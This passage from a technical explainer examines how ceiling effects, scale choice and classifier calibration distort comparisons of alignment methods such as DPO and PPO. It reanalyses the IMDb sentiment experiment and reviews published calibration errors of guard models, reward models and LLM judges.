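| Mean probability | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| Mean log-odds | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Expected failures per 1,000 answers | 47 | 52 |
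| Share of answers scoring below 0.9 | 0% | 10% |

Policy A has the higher mean probability, but policy B has the higher mean log-odds. On the probability scale, each of B's strong answers scores only 0.045 higher than A's, while each weak answer scores 0.453 lower, so nine strong answers don't quite make up for one weak one. On the log-odds scale, a strong answer scores 3 higher and a weak one 3 lower, so B's mean is well above A's. With these values, the two averages disagree whenever the share of weak answers is between about 9% and 50%.

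Mean probability rises most when a method fixes answers that are likely to fail, and hardly at all when it improves answers that are already safe. Mean log-odds rises equally for equal steps anywhere on the scale, so raising one answer's log-odds from 0 to 1 adds as much as raising another's from 6 to 7, even though the first step cuts the chance of failure from 500 to 269 per thousand and the second from 2.5 to 0.9 per thousand.

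The better average depends on the purpose. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate and every failure does the same harm, mean probability gives the expected harm on prompts like those in the test, and A is the better policy to release. Mean log-odds can be a better guide to performance on harder prompts. If harder prompts lowered the log-odds of every answer by 3, A's mean probability would drop to 0.50 and B's only to 0.86, so B would lead on both averages. Real prompts are unlikely to lower all the log-odds equally, but the example shows how much of B's advantage the ceiling hid.

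A few extreme scores can dominate mean log-odds. A probability of 0.999999 has about twice the log-odds of 0.999. If the classifier's output rounds to exactly 1, the evaluator has to cap the log-odds, and the choice of cap can decide which policy scores higher. Neither average measures how severe the failures are, so a policy with fewer but much worse failures could score higher on both.

Sorting each policy's scores from lowest to highest is a quick way to check whether the ranking depends on the scale. If every score in one policy's list is at least as high as the score at the same position in the other's, that policy ranks higher on every increasing scale. Policies A and B fail this check because B is worse in the bottom tenth and better everywhere else.

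Rankings of language models also change when evaluators replace average accuracy with an estimate of ability. Li and colleagues found that between 23% and 31% of more than 3,000 models moved by over ten places, though ten places is a small move in a list that long. They also found that models with identical accuracy could have different estimated abilities. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) suggests that estimating ability could delay saturation, because an ability estimate, unlike accuracy, doesn't count every question equally.

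Estimating ability has limits when all the models answer the same questions. If the questions separate models equally well and guessing plays no part, ranking the models by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by number of correct answers. Ability estimates also can't separate two models that answer every question correctly.

### Gains that seem confined to hard prompts

Researchers often report that a new method helps mainly on hard prompts. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor (the method) depends on another (the difficulty). A ceiling can create an interaction by itself. Suppose the new method adds one unit of log-odds on every prompt. The pass rate rises from 50% to 73% on hard prompts, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% on easy ones.

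A ceiling can also hide an interaction. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 54% on hard prompts and from 95% to 99% on easy ones, both gains are four percentage points. In log-odds, the gain is 0.16 on hard prompts and 1.65 on easy ones, about ten times as much.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, set out the problem for memory research. In a made-up experiment, people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. The recall scores alone can't show whether people forget faster in that condition, because the answer depends on the curve that relates the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus applied four possible curves to the same scores. With two of them, forgetting was faster in the condition with the larger drop. With another, it was equally fast in both conditions, and with the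 last, it was faster in the condition with the smaller drop.

According to Loftus, if researchers know only that the curve always rises, they can trust an interaction only when it involves a crossover, such as when one method beats another on hard prompts but loses to it on easy ones. Stretching or squeezing the scale can change the size of those two gaps, but not which method is ahead in either.

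More patterns are reliable if the curve flattens steadily, as the logistic curve does above 0.5, and Loftus worked out which ones. When all the scores are above 0.5, a method that gains at least as many percentage points on easy prompts as on hard ones has improved latent quality more on the easy prompts. If it gains fewer on the easy prompts, which is the pattern a ceiling produces, the result is ambiguous.

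Loftus also held that a simple difference between two conditions is safe to interpret if the curve always rises. This is true if each condition has a single underlying probability, but it can fail for averages over many answers, as it does for policies A and B. Even a crossover is therefore safe to interpret only if the ranking on each set of prompts doesn't depend on the scale.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The increases are equal in kilometres per hour but unequal in minutes, and neither unit is wrong. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if a change of scale can make it disappear. Of 66 significant two-factor interactions in one year of *Psychology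 and Aging*, they classed only four as nonremovable.

People often claim that an alignment method helps on hard prompts and makes no difference on easy ones. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this kind of pattern borderline, because it is nonremovable only if the effect on easy prompts is exactly zero. Near a ceiling, a test is unlikely to detect a small effect, so a non-significant result on easy prompts is weak evidence of no effect.

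Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, measured how often this leads researchers astray. They generated pass-or-fail data from a logistic model with no interaction, then analysed it with ordinary linear regression, which works in percentage points. An approximation to the logistic curve explains what goes wrong. If the pass probability is $\sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 z)$, then expanding it produces the term

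$$-\tfrac{1}{8}\,\beta_0\beta_1\beta_2\,xz,$$

which looks exactly like an interaction between $x$ and $z$. In a comparison of methods, $x$ could stand for the method and $z$ for how easy the prompt is. When most answers pass, $\beta_0$ is positive. If the method also helps, the term is negative, so the method appears to help less on easy prompts.

With two equally strong effects and an overall pass rate above 75%, linear regression found too many false interactions at every sample size from 250 to 1,000. Larger samples made the problem worse because the spurious term was estimated more precisely. Logistic regression kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, but it had an advantage because the data were generated from a logistic model. Domingue and colleagues also cite a real study of depression in which linear regression found a significant interaction between genetic risk and trauma,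 but logistic regression did not.

Ratings have the same problem. Embretson (1996), in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*, notes that changing the scale can reduce or eliminate interactions in total test scores. Morse and Johanson found that raw scores from items with several response categories, as on a rating scale, produced too many false interactions under some conditions, and that converting them to estimates on a latent scale reduced the problem. Domingue and colleagues are less hopeful about scales whose distortion is unknown, because there is then no way to choose the right correction.

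Some evaluations of language models already analyse interactions in log-odds. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) compares ways of coordinating several model calls on one problem. In three sets of results, the benefit of a method did not vary significantly with the difficulty of the problem ($p$ = 0.69, 0.97 and 0.87), but it did vary significantly with the language model used. The results don't support the idea that these methods work better on hard problems, though a non-significant interaction doesn't prove that the benefit was constant.

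Log-odds don't always remove the effect of a ceiling. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in many languages, found that a model's size mattered less in languages with more resources. A ceiling could have produced this pattern, since a quarter of the combinations of model and language had accuracy above 90%. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English, which left no combination above 90%. The interaction between size and resources remained, but they concluded that the ceiling had contributed a quarter to a third of the original estimate, even though the analysis used log-odds. One possible reason is that errors in a test can keep scores below 1, which makes the log-odds level off too.

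### What a ceiling does to t-tests and analysis of variance

Censoring, which gives every answer above a cut-off the same score, also disrupts the standard tests for comparing averages. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, and analysis of variance (ANOVA) extends the comparison to three or more groups. Liu and Wang reviewed how 96 articles in psychology and education handled ceiling and floor effects. Of the articles that used t-tests, 57% treated scores at the limit as true values, as did 70% of those that used ANOVA.

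Liu and Wang then simulated the consequences for groups of 25 to 500 people. They drew true values from normal distributions and applied a ceiling that gave 10%, 20% or 30% of the reference group the maximum score. When both groups had the same spread, the t-test gave about the right number of false positives, but it underestimated real differences. With 30% of the reference group at the ceiling, it underestimated a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations by about 13%. With 20% at the ceiling, 200 people per group and a true difference of half a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval contained the true difference only 57% of the time.

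Unequal spreads caused much larger errors. Suppose two groups have the same true average of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, and 20% of the first group scores at the ceiling. The ceiling lowers the first group's average by 0.11 and the second group's by 0.27, because more of the second group's values lie far above it. This creates a false difference of 0.16. In the simulations, the t-test gave a significant result in 12% of trials with 50 people per group and 33% with 200. ANOVA with three groups of 200 had a false positive rate of 36%.

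The error can reverse which group appears better. When the more variable group was truly better by 0.2 standard deviations and 30% of the reference group was at the ceiling, the average estimate of the difference was slightly negative. The same error could affect a comparison of alignment methods if one makes answers uniformly good and another makes most of them excellent but leaves a few poor ones.

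Liu and Wang compared four ways of handling the scores. These are the false alarm rates for a t-test with 200 people per group, 20% of the reference group at the ceiling and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5:

| Treatment of scores at the ceiling | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Treat them as true values | 33.3% |
| Delete them | 93.3% |
| Use a Tobit model | 11.4% |
| Use Liu and Wang's correction | 2.6% |

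Deleting the top scores is the worst option, because it removes the best answers and removes more of them from the group with the wider spread. The standard Tobit model assumes both groups have the same spread. Liu and Wang's correction estimates each group's average and spread separately, using the scores below the ceiling and the share of scores at it.

The correction assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution, and the simulations had at most 30% of the reference group at the ceiling. If 95% of a policy's answers have the maximum score, the correction estimates the average true value of all the answers using only the lowest 5%. It can't work for pass-or-fail data, because every score below the ceiling is 0 and there is no spread to estimate from.

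## Comparing methods on a classifier's probability: the film-review experiment

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO compared it with PPO on a task where a classifier provided the reward. Several later papers repeated the task, which is simple enough that one can work out by hand how the reward's upper limit affects the results.

### The 2023 experiment

Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, to complete IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. They first fine-tuned it on IMDb reviews to get the reference policy. Each prompt was the opening of a review, 2 to 8 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). An existing sentiment classifier, which estimates the probability that a review is positive, served as the true reward. The researchers could therefore compute the true reward for every completion, whereas it is unknown when people are the judges.

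For training data, the researchers sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and paired them in all six possible ways, giving 150,000 pairs. In each pair, they labelled the completion with the higher classifier probability as preferred. They trained both DPO and the reward model for PPO on these pairs. Another version of PPO, PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), took its rewards directly from the classifier. The researchers ran PPO-GT with a public library's code and with their own, which normalized the rewards and had better-tuned settings. They also tested two simpler methods as baselines.

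The researchers did 22 training runs, varying the setting that controls how far a policy may move from the reference policy. For DPO this was $\beta$, with values from 0.05 to 5. For PPO it was a target KL divergence of 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats (units based on natural logarithms). After every 100 training steps, they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence and plotted one against the other. The upper edge of a method's points is its frontier, the highest reward it reached at each KL divergence.

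Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO's trade-off "strictly dominates" PPO's, meaning that DPO earned more reward for the same KL divergence. DPO also had a better frontier than PPO-GT, even though PPO-GT had access to the true reward. They published the frontier only as a plot, so readers have to estimate the gaps by eye. Each DPO and PPO run used a different setting, so the plot doesn't show how much results would vary between runs with the same setting.

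### How a maximum reward limits KL divergence

The calculation below takes the reward $r$ to be the classifier's probability, which lies between 0 and 1. For a given prompt, the policy with the highest average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because $r$ is between 0 and 1, the multiplier is between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. $Z$ is an average of these multipliers, so it is at least 1, and no answer can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, taken under the new policy, so it can't exceed $1/\beta$, which is 10 nats for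 $\beta = 0.1$ and 1 nat for $\beta = 1$. A reward with no maximum or minimum has no such limit.

Jensen's inequality gives a tighter limit. It implies that $\ln Z$ is at least the reference policy's average reward divided by $\beta$, so the KL divergence is at most the gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy averages 0.5, the gain can't exceed 0.5, and the limit for $\beta = 0.1$ drops to 5 nats.

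The KL divergence at which the reward stops rising depends on how often the reference policy already writes reviews that score near the maximum, so it can't be read from either limit. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's completions for a prompt score about 1. A policy that writes only those completions, in the same proportions as before, makes each of them five times as likely. Its KL divergence is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 nats, and its average reward is already about 1, so further KL divergence can't noticeably raise the reward.

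If the other 80% of completions score 0, the whole ideal frontier is easy to calculate. A policy that gives a share $m$ of its answers from the high-scoring group has an average reward of $m$, and its KL divergence is at least

$$m \ln\frac{m}{0.2} + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{0.8}.$$

| Average reward | Lowest possible KL (nats) | $\beta$ that leads there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
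| 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.54 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 1.60 | 0.12 |

In this example, the optimal policies for $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$ both have an average reward above 0.999 and a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats. Halving $\beta$ makes almost no difference because there is almost no reward left to gain.

The average KL divergence needed to score about 1 is larger when prompts differ, for example when some already sound negative and few of their completions score that high. If 38% of completions score about 1 on half of the prompts and only 2% do on the other half, the overall share is still 20%, but the average KL divergence needed rises to 2.4 nats.

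### Which part of the plot can separate methods

The comparison is clearest on the left of the plot, where reward is still rising. If two methods have the same KL divergence there and one earns a reward of 0.8 while the other earns 0.6, the first is better at increasing reward for a given divergence from the reference policy. Neither reward is close to the maximum, so the gap between them is a fair measure of how much the methods differ.

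When scores are near their maximum, the horizontal distance between two methods' curves is more useful than the vertical distance. A method that first reaches 0.95 at 2 nats is more efficient than one that first reaches it at 6 nats, even if both later reach 0.99.

Further right, the plot can show only that one policy moved further than it needed to for this reward. A policy with a reward of 0.990 at 5 nats dominates one with 0.985 at 10 nats, but the 0.005 gap in reward is weak evidence of which writes more positive reviews. The second policy's extra movement might also have changed something the classifier doesn't measure, for better or worse. Plotting log-odds instead of probability would stretch the gap, but this helps only if the classifier's highest probabilities are accurate.

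PPO's lowest KL target was 3 nats. With that much KL divergence, an ideal policy could score about 1 on any prompt where at least 5% of the reference policy's completions do, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. If most prompts are like this, all four PPO targets lie on the flat part of the reward-KL curve, and only checkpoints from earlier in training can fall on the rising part. The claim that DPO strictly dominates is therefore most informative at low KL divergence. At high KL divergence, DPO's advantage may come from small differences in reward or from PPO moving further from the reference policy than necessary.

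*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) later repeated the experiment with an existing sentiment classifier and six values of $\beta$. Its plot caption describes the ceiling directly, placing the best position in the top left corner, "where perfect reward is achieved" with the least divergence.

### Near-ties in the training pairs

The ceiling also affects the training data. Labelling the higher-scoring completion as preferred treats a pair with probabilities of 0.997 and 0.995 the same as a pair with 0.99 and 0.02. If each completion had an independent 20% chance of scoring about 1, both would do so in 4% of pairs, or 6,000 of the 150,000. With a 50% chance, both would do so in 37,500 pairs.

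With the classifier's probability as the reward, the Bradley–Terry model would give the 0.997 completion a 50.05% chance of winning against the 0.995 one, and the 0.99 completion only a 72.5% chance against the 0.02 one. In the experiment, the higher-scoring completion always won, so the labels recorded the order of the scores but not the distance between them. Widening the gaps between rewards always improves the fit to such labels, so a reward that fits them perfectly has no maximum. The limit of $1/\beta$ therefore doesn't apply to the DPO runs, whose policies could move further than the optimal policy for the bounded reward.

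PPO-GT used the probabilities themselves, so scores of 0.997 and 0.995 differed by only 0.002 before normalization. DPO initially gave a pair with those scores as much weight as any other. Learning that preference could move the policy away from the reference policy while adding almost nothing to the plotted reward. If anything, near-ties should have put DPO at a disadvantage against PPO-GT, so they are a poor explanation for DPO's lead.

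Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, changed DPO to take the size of the gap into account. Their method, ODPO, minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \Delta\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\Delta$ is the offset. With $\Delta = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. In the sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues set $\Delta$ to the logarithm of the difference between the two answers' scores. The score of a negative review was its probability of being positive, and the score of a positive review was that probability plus 1, which widened the gap between positive and negative reviews.

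The effect is easiest to see at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy and every $\hat r$ is 0. A pair then pushes on the policy with strength $\sigma(\Delta)$, which is $g/(1+g)$ for a score gap of $g$.

| Probabilities in the pair | Score gap $g$ | Strength in DPO | Strength in ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 and 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
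| 0.99 and 0.02 | 1.97 | 0.5 | 0.66 |

ODPO almost ignores the near-tie, which is sensible if a difference of 0.002 is only a quirk of the classifier. But the ceiling may have compressed a real difference, because the near-tie's gap in log-odds is 0.51, the same as between probabilities of 0.50 and about 0.63. The clearest pair's gap is about 1,000 times the near-tie's in ODPO's scores, but only about 17 times in log-odds.

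Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2-large with 14 values of $\beta$ and sampled from each policy with two random seeds. They compared the methods by counting each one's points on the joint frontier. ODPO's share was 100% with 5,000 training pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000. A method can have a 100% share even if its lead is tiny. This matters most with 10,000 pairs, where the average probability of a positive review came close to 1 and the KL divergence was about ten times larger than with 7,500.

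The test of different offsets, which used 5,000 pairs, is more informative because the rewards were lower. ODPO reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 with the logarithmic offset, but needed a KL divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward with the plain difference in scores. ODPO did better than DPO with all three offsets tested.

These figures also give a rough idea of where the plot flattens. If the reward is an average probability, no policy can reach 0.8 with 0.4 nats unless the reference policy already averages at least 0.36. With an average that high, and if the reference scores were all close to 0 or 1, about 1 nat would be enough to reach the maximum, less than in the example with 20%.

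ODPO's advantage was less consistent on summaries, where GPT-4 compared the two methods' outputs directly. On 100 prompts, ODPO won between 48% and 62% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is.

### Log-odds as the reward

An earlier experiment had avoided the ceiling at 1. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. They trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews and used its "log odds that a review is positive" as the reward. The log odds are the input to the classifier's final logistic function, which converts them to a probability between 0 and 1.

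Using the classifier's log-odds as the reward leads to a very different optimal policy from using its probability $p$. With $\beta = 1$, the log-odds reward multiplies an answer's reference probability by $p/(1-p)$ before normalization. This multiplier is 99 when $p = 0.99$ and 999 when $p = 0.999$, so the second answer gains about ten times as much. With the probability reward, the second answer gains only 0.9% more than the first. A log-odds reward therefore keeps pushing the policy towards more extreme answers after a probability reward has almost stopped.

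Ziegler and colleagues also estimated the ideal frontier by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for the optimal policy. After training on 2 million continuations, PPO was well below the estimated optimum, but more training closed most of the gap. They could not estimate the optimum at large KL divergences, because the best continuations there are too rare in samples from the reference policy, but the reward kept rising in that range.

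Using the classifier's log-odds as the reward removes the ceiling, but a higher reward still didn't mean that people liked the text better. In 77% of 1,024 passages, human judges preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to one trained on the log-odds. Some of the mismatch may come from the change of material, since the classifier had learned from product reviews and the judges were looking for "positive and happy" continuations of fiction.

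Later versions of the film-review task use both kinds of reward. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) follows Ziegler and colleagues in using log-odds as the reward, taken from a classifier trained on IMDb. Its method, EXO, earned more reward than DPO at the same KL divergence, both when training on preference pairs and with a reward model. Log-odds aren't capped at 1, so a ceiling there can't have produced or hidden that difference.

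*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same ready-made classifier as the DPO paper and reports a better frontier than DPO's. *Cal-DPO* (2024) describes its reward as log-odds and cites the DPO paper for this, but that paper states its labelling rule in terms of probabilities. Frontiers from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the task and the language model are the same. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to state which scale the reward uses.

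### DPO and PPO in later comparisons

The 2023 experiment still shows that DPO can raise a known reward efficiently without a separate reward model, and that it did better than the versions of PPO tested, as long as its lead holds in the rising part of the plot. The experiment can't show which method writes the more positive reviews once nearly all the reviews score close to 1.

The DPO paper has other evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier, with scores far from their maximum. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. In a separate study, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

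*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF with DPO, first assuming unlimited data and perfect training. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is inadequate, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. The two methods perform equally well if both models are adequate, and either method can do better if neither model is.

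One test used GPT-2-large with a harmlessness reward and a version of DPO that collects new pairs during training. RLHF outperformed DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when, instead, only the last block and output layer of the reward model were trained. In another test, with between 1,000 and 9,000 training examples, a separate reward model learned preferences more accurately than DPO did, especially when examples were scarce.

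Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win in the film-review experiment to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs (passes through the data). This could explain why DPO beat ordinary PPO, but not why it also beat PPO-GT, which used the true reward and should have done at least as well as DPO under their theory. More likely, PPO-GT didn't find the best policy for its reward. The gap that Ziegler and colleagues closed with longer training shows that PPO can stop well short of the optimum. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments by Xu and colleagues in which PPO consistently beat DPO after changes such as larger batches and a gradually updated reference policy.

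On the film-review task, *Cal-DPO* reports a reward of 0.626 for PPO and 0.617 for DPO, reversing their order in the 2023 results. Its own method scored 0.645 and the reference policy 0.539. Whether these numbers are probabilities or log-odds, they are far from a ceiling, so compression near the maximum can't explain why PPO and DPO scored so close together. But the results table gives only one score per method and no KL divergence, so it can't show which method had the better frontier.

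The choice of training pairs can also move the frontier. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) used DPO throughout and varied only the 175 pairs it trained on. In one test they chose among 1,000 prompts with two completions each, and in another they chose one pair from eight completions for each of 175 prompts. Pairs chosen to be informative about the best policy gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary pairs. A comparison of methods is therefore fair only if each method has the same chance to benefit from good pairs.

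The ranking of methods is not stable on other tasks either. Li (2026) carried out about 240 training runs with shared code and data for *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.0% with a variant of GRPO, 49.1% with DPO and 38.7% with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. With 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%. SimPO had clearly caught up, but its lead of 1.9 points on 1,319 test problems is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. Li did not run the GRPO variant at the larger size.

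Li also trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, five times each. None of the other 19 was significantly better than the original after correction for the number of comparisons. The best scored 4.1 points higher than the original, so the test could have missed a real improvement.

Five methods that had differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. They all scored about 27%, so a ceiling at 100% can't explain the similar scores. The standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so chance alone could account for the remaining differences.

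## Checking what the classifier's probability means

The opening example's figures of 14 and 6 harmful answers per thousand hold only if the classifier's average probabilities, 0.986 and 0.994, match how often answers are harmless. An error of one percentage point in those probabilities would be larger than the gap between the two models.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If a safety classifier is calibrated, people should judge 97 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.97 to be harmless.

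A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. The evaluator sorts human-labelled answers into bins by the classifier's probability that they are harmless, then plots the share of harmless answers in each bin against the bin's average probability. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Where points fall below the diagonal, its probabilities are too high.

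Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of those answers that people find harmless, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average probability. Many papers use the classifier's confidence in whichever label it picks, rather than the probability of one fixed label.

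Suppose people label 1,000 answers. The 900 in the top bin have an average predicted probability of being harmless of 0.98, and people find 95% of them harmless. The other 100 average 0.70, and people find 60% of them harmless. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.9 \times 0.03 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.037$. The classifier's average probability across all the answers is 0.952, which implies 48 harmful answers, but people find 85.

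*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than the error in the average score. An ECE measured on a policy's own answers therefore limits how wrong that policy's average can be. To guarantee the order of two policies that score 0.986 and 0.994, the ECE would have to be below 0.004 for each. The order may still be right with a higher ECE, because the two policies' errors may be similar and cancel out.

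ECE can also be misleadingly low. With ten equal bins, every probability above 0.9 falls into the same bin. If half the answers in it score 0.92 but are harmless 97% of the time, and the other half score 0.99 but are harmless 94% of the time, the errors cancel and the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. Near a ceiling, bins with equal numbers of answers or equal widths in log-odds work better.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a classifier that gives every answer the same probability has an ECE of zero if that probability equals the overall fraction of harmless answers. Such a classifier can't distinguish any two policies. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for harmless, 0 for harmful). It is useful alongside ECE because it also penalizes a failure to tell answers apart.

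### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Neural classifiers tend to be overconfident because of how they learn. Training usually minimizes the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. Those extreme probabilities are often unjustified on new examples.

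Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier whose error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training, while its log loss on the same images got worse. The network chose the correct label more often even as its probability estimates became less accurate. Deeper and wider networks had higher expected calibration error (ECE), although the researchers did not claim to have proved the cause.

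Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It divides the classifier's log-odds $z$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting them to a probability:

$$p_T = \sigma(z/T)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, 0.99 becomes 0.909 and 0.999 becomes 0.969. The evaluator chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. For one 110-layer image classifier, fitting $T$ alone cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Platt scaling is slightly more flexible because it fits both $a$ and $b$ in $\sigma(az+b)$.

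Dividing all log-odds by the same positive number keeps individual answers in the same order, but it can change the order of policies' average probabilities, because an average depends on the distances between scores. This can happen with the earlier example of policy A, whose answers all have log-odds of 3, and policy B, which has 90% of its answers at 6 and 10% at 0.

| Temperature | Average for A | Average for B | Higher average |
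|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.948 | A |
| 1.1 | 0.939 | 0.946 | B |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.907 | B |

B is ahead at any temperature above about 1.04. An evaluator who reports the uncorrected averages implicitly assumes that the right temperature is 1, and checking that assumption requires human labels.

### Measurements from safety classifiers, reward models and LLM judges

Published calibration errors are far larger than 0.004. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models that flag unsafe prompts or answers. Most of the predictions they examined in detail had confidence above 90%, but their accuracy was often lower than their confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested newer guard models, including its own LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at classifying,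 but their probabilities were less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's.

For a reward model, calibration often concerns the probability that people prefer one answer to another, as *RewardUQ* (2026) defines it. *WildReward* (2026) fitted Platt scaling on half of a benchmark and measured this kind of calibration on the other half. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead grouped scores into bad, normal and good, and compared these groups with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

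LLM judges have the same problem. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were correct. Afrin and Shihab asked judges to state the probability that an answer was correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, instead computed probabilities from the internal outputs of a judge that was supplying the reward for training on mathematics problems. They compared an ordinary judge with their company FuturixAI's judge, which has a specially trained output layer.

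| Study | What it tested | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Nine guard models, classifying answers | 11.4% to 28.0% |
| *Safety Reconstructed* | LLaDA-Guard, the best calibrated in its test | 8.75% |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | A baseline and two trained reward models | 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2% |
| *WildReward* | A reward model after Platt scaling | 2.8% |
| Afrin and Shihab | Eight small LLM judges, before correction | 39.3% |
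| Agnihotri and Kapoor | An ordinary judge and FuturixAI's judge | 14.1% and 7.4% |

The figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different tasks, labels and bins. Many of the tests also contain harder cases than a safety comparison in which nearly every answer is harmless. ECE can be very low on easy cases, and Guo and colleagues found values below 1% on two datasets where classifiers made few errors. But even the lowest figure in the table is about seven times the 0.4% needed to guarantee the order in the opening example.

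Some outputs between 0 and 1 are not meant as probabilities. A reward model trained on preferences learns only the differences in reward between answers, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves its predictions unchanged. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the logistic function to single rewards from a widely used model. The average result was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

### Why calibration may not carry over to trained policies

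Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as the test examples. Alignment training violates this assumption because it is meant to change which answers the policy gives.

Suppose a classifier gives two kinds of answer a 0.99 probability of being harmless. Of the reference policy's answers with this score, 95% are plain refusals, all harmless. The other 5% open with a warning and then discuss the request, and a fifth of these are harmful. Overall, 1% are harmful, so the classifier is calibrated at 0.99 on the reference policy. If one alignment method makes the policy give the two kinds equally often, 10% of its answers will be harmful, while a method that produces only plain refusals will have none. Both policies still score 0.99, and rescaling the classifier's probabilities with a single temperature cannot make that score correct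 for both.

The risk depends on how each method uses the classifier. PPO with the classifier's score as its reward reinforces any wording that raises the score, whether or not the answer is better. Best-of-N sampling picks the highest of many scores, so it also picks answers whose scores are too high by chance. DPO on human preferences avoids both problems, but its answers may still differ from those used to train the classifier. Comparing two policies with a classifier that was used to train one of them therefore tends to favour that policy.

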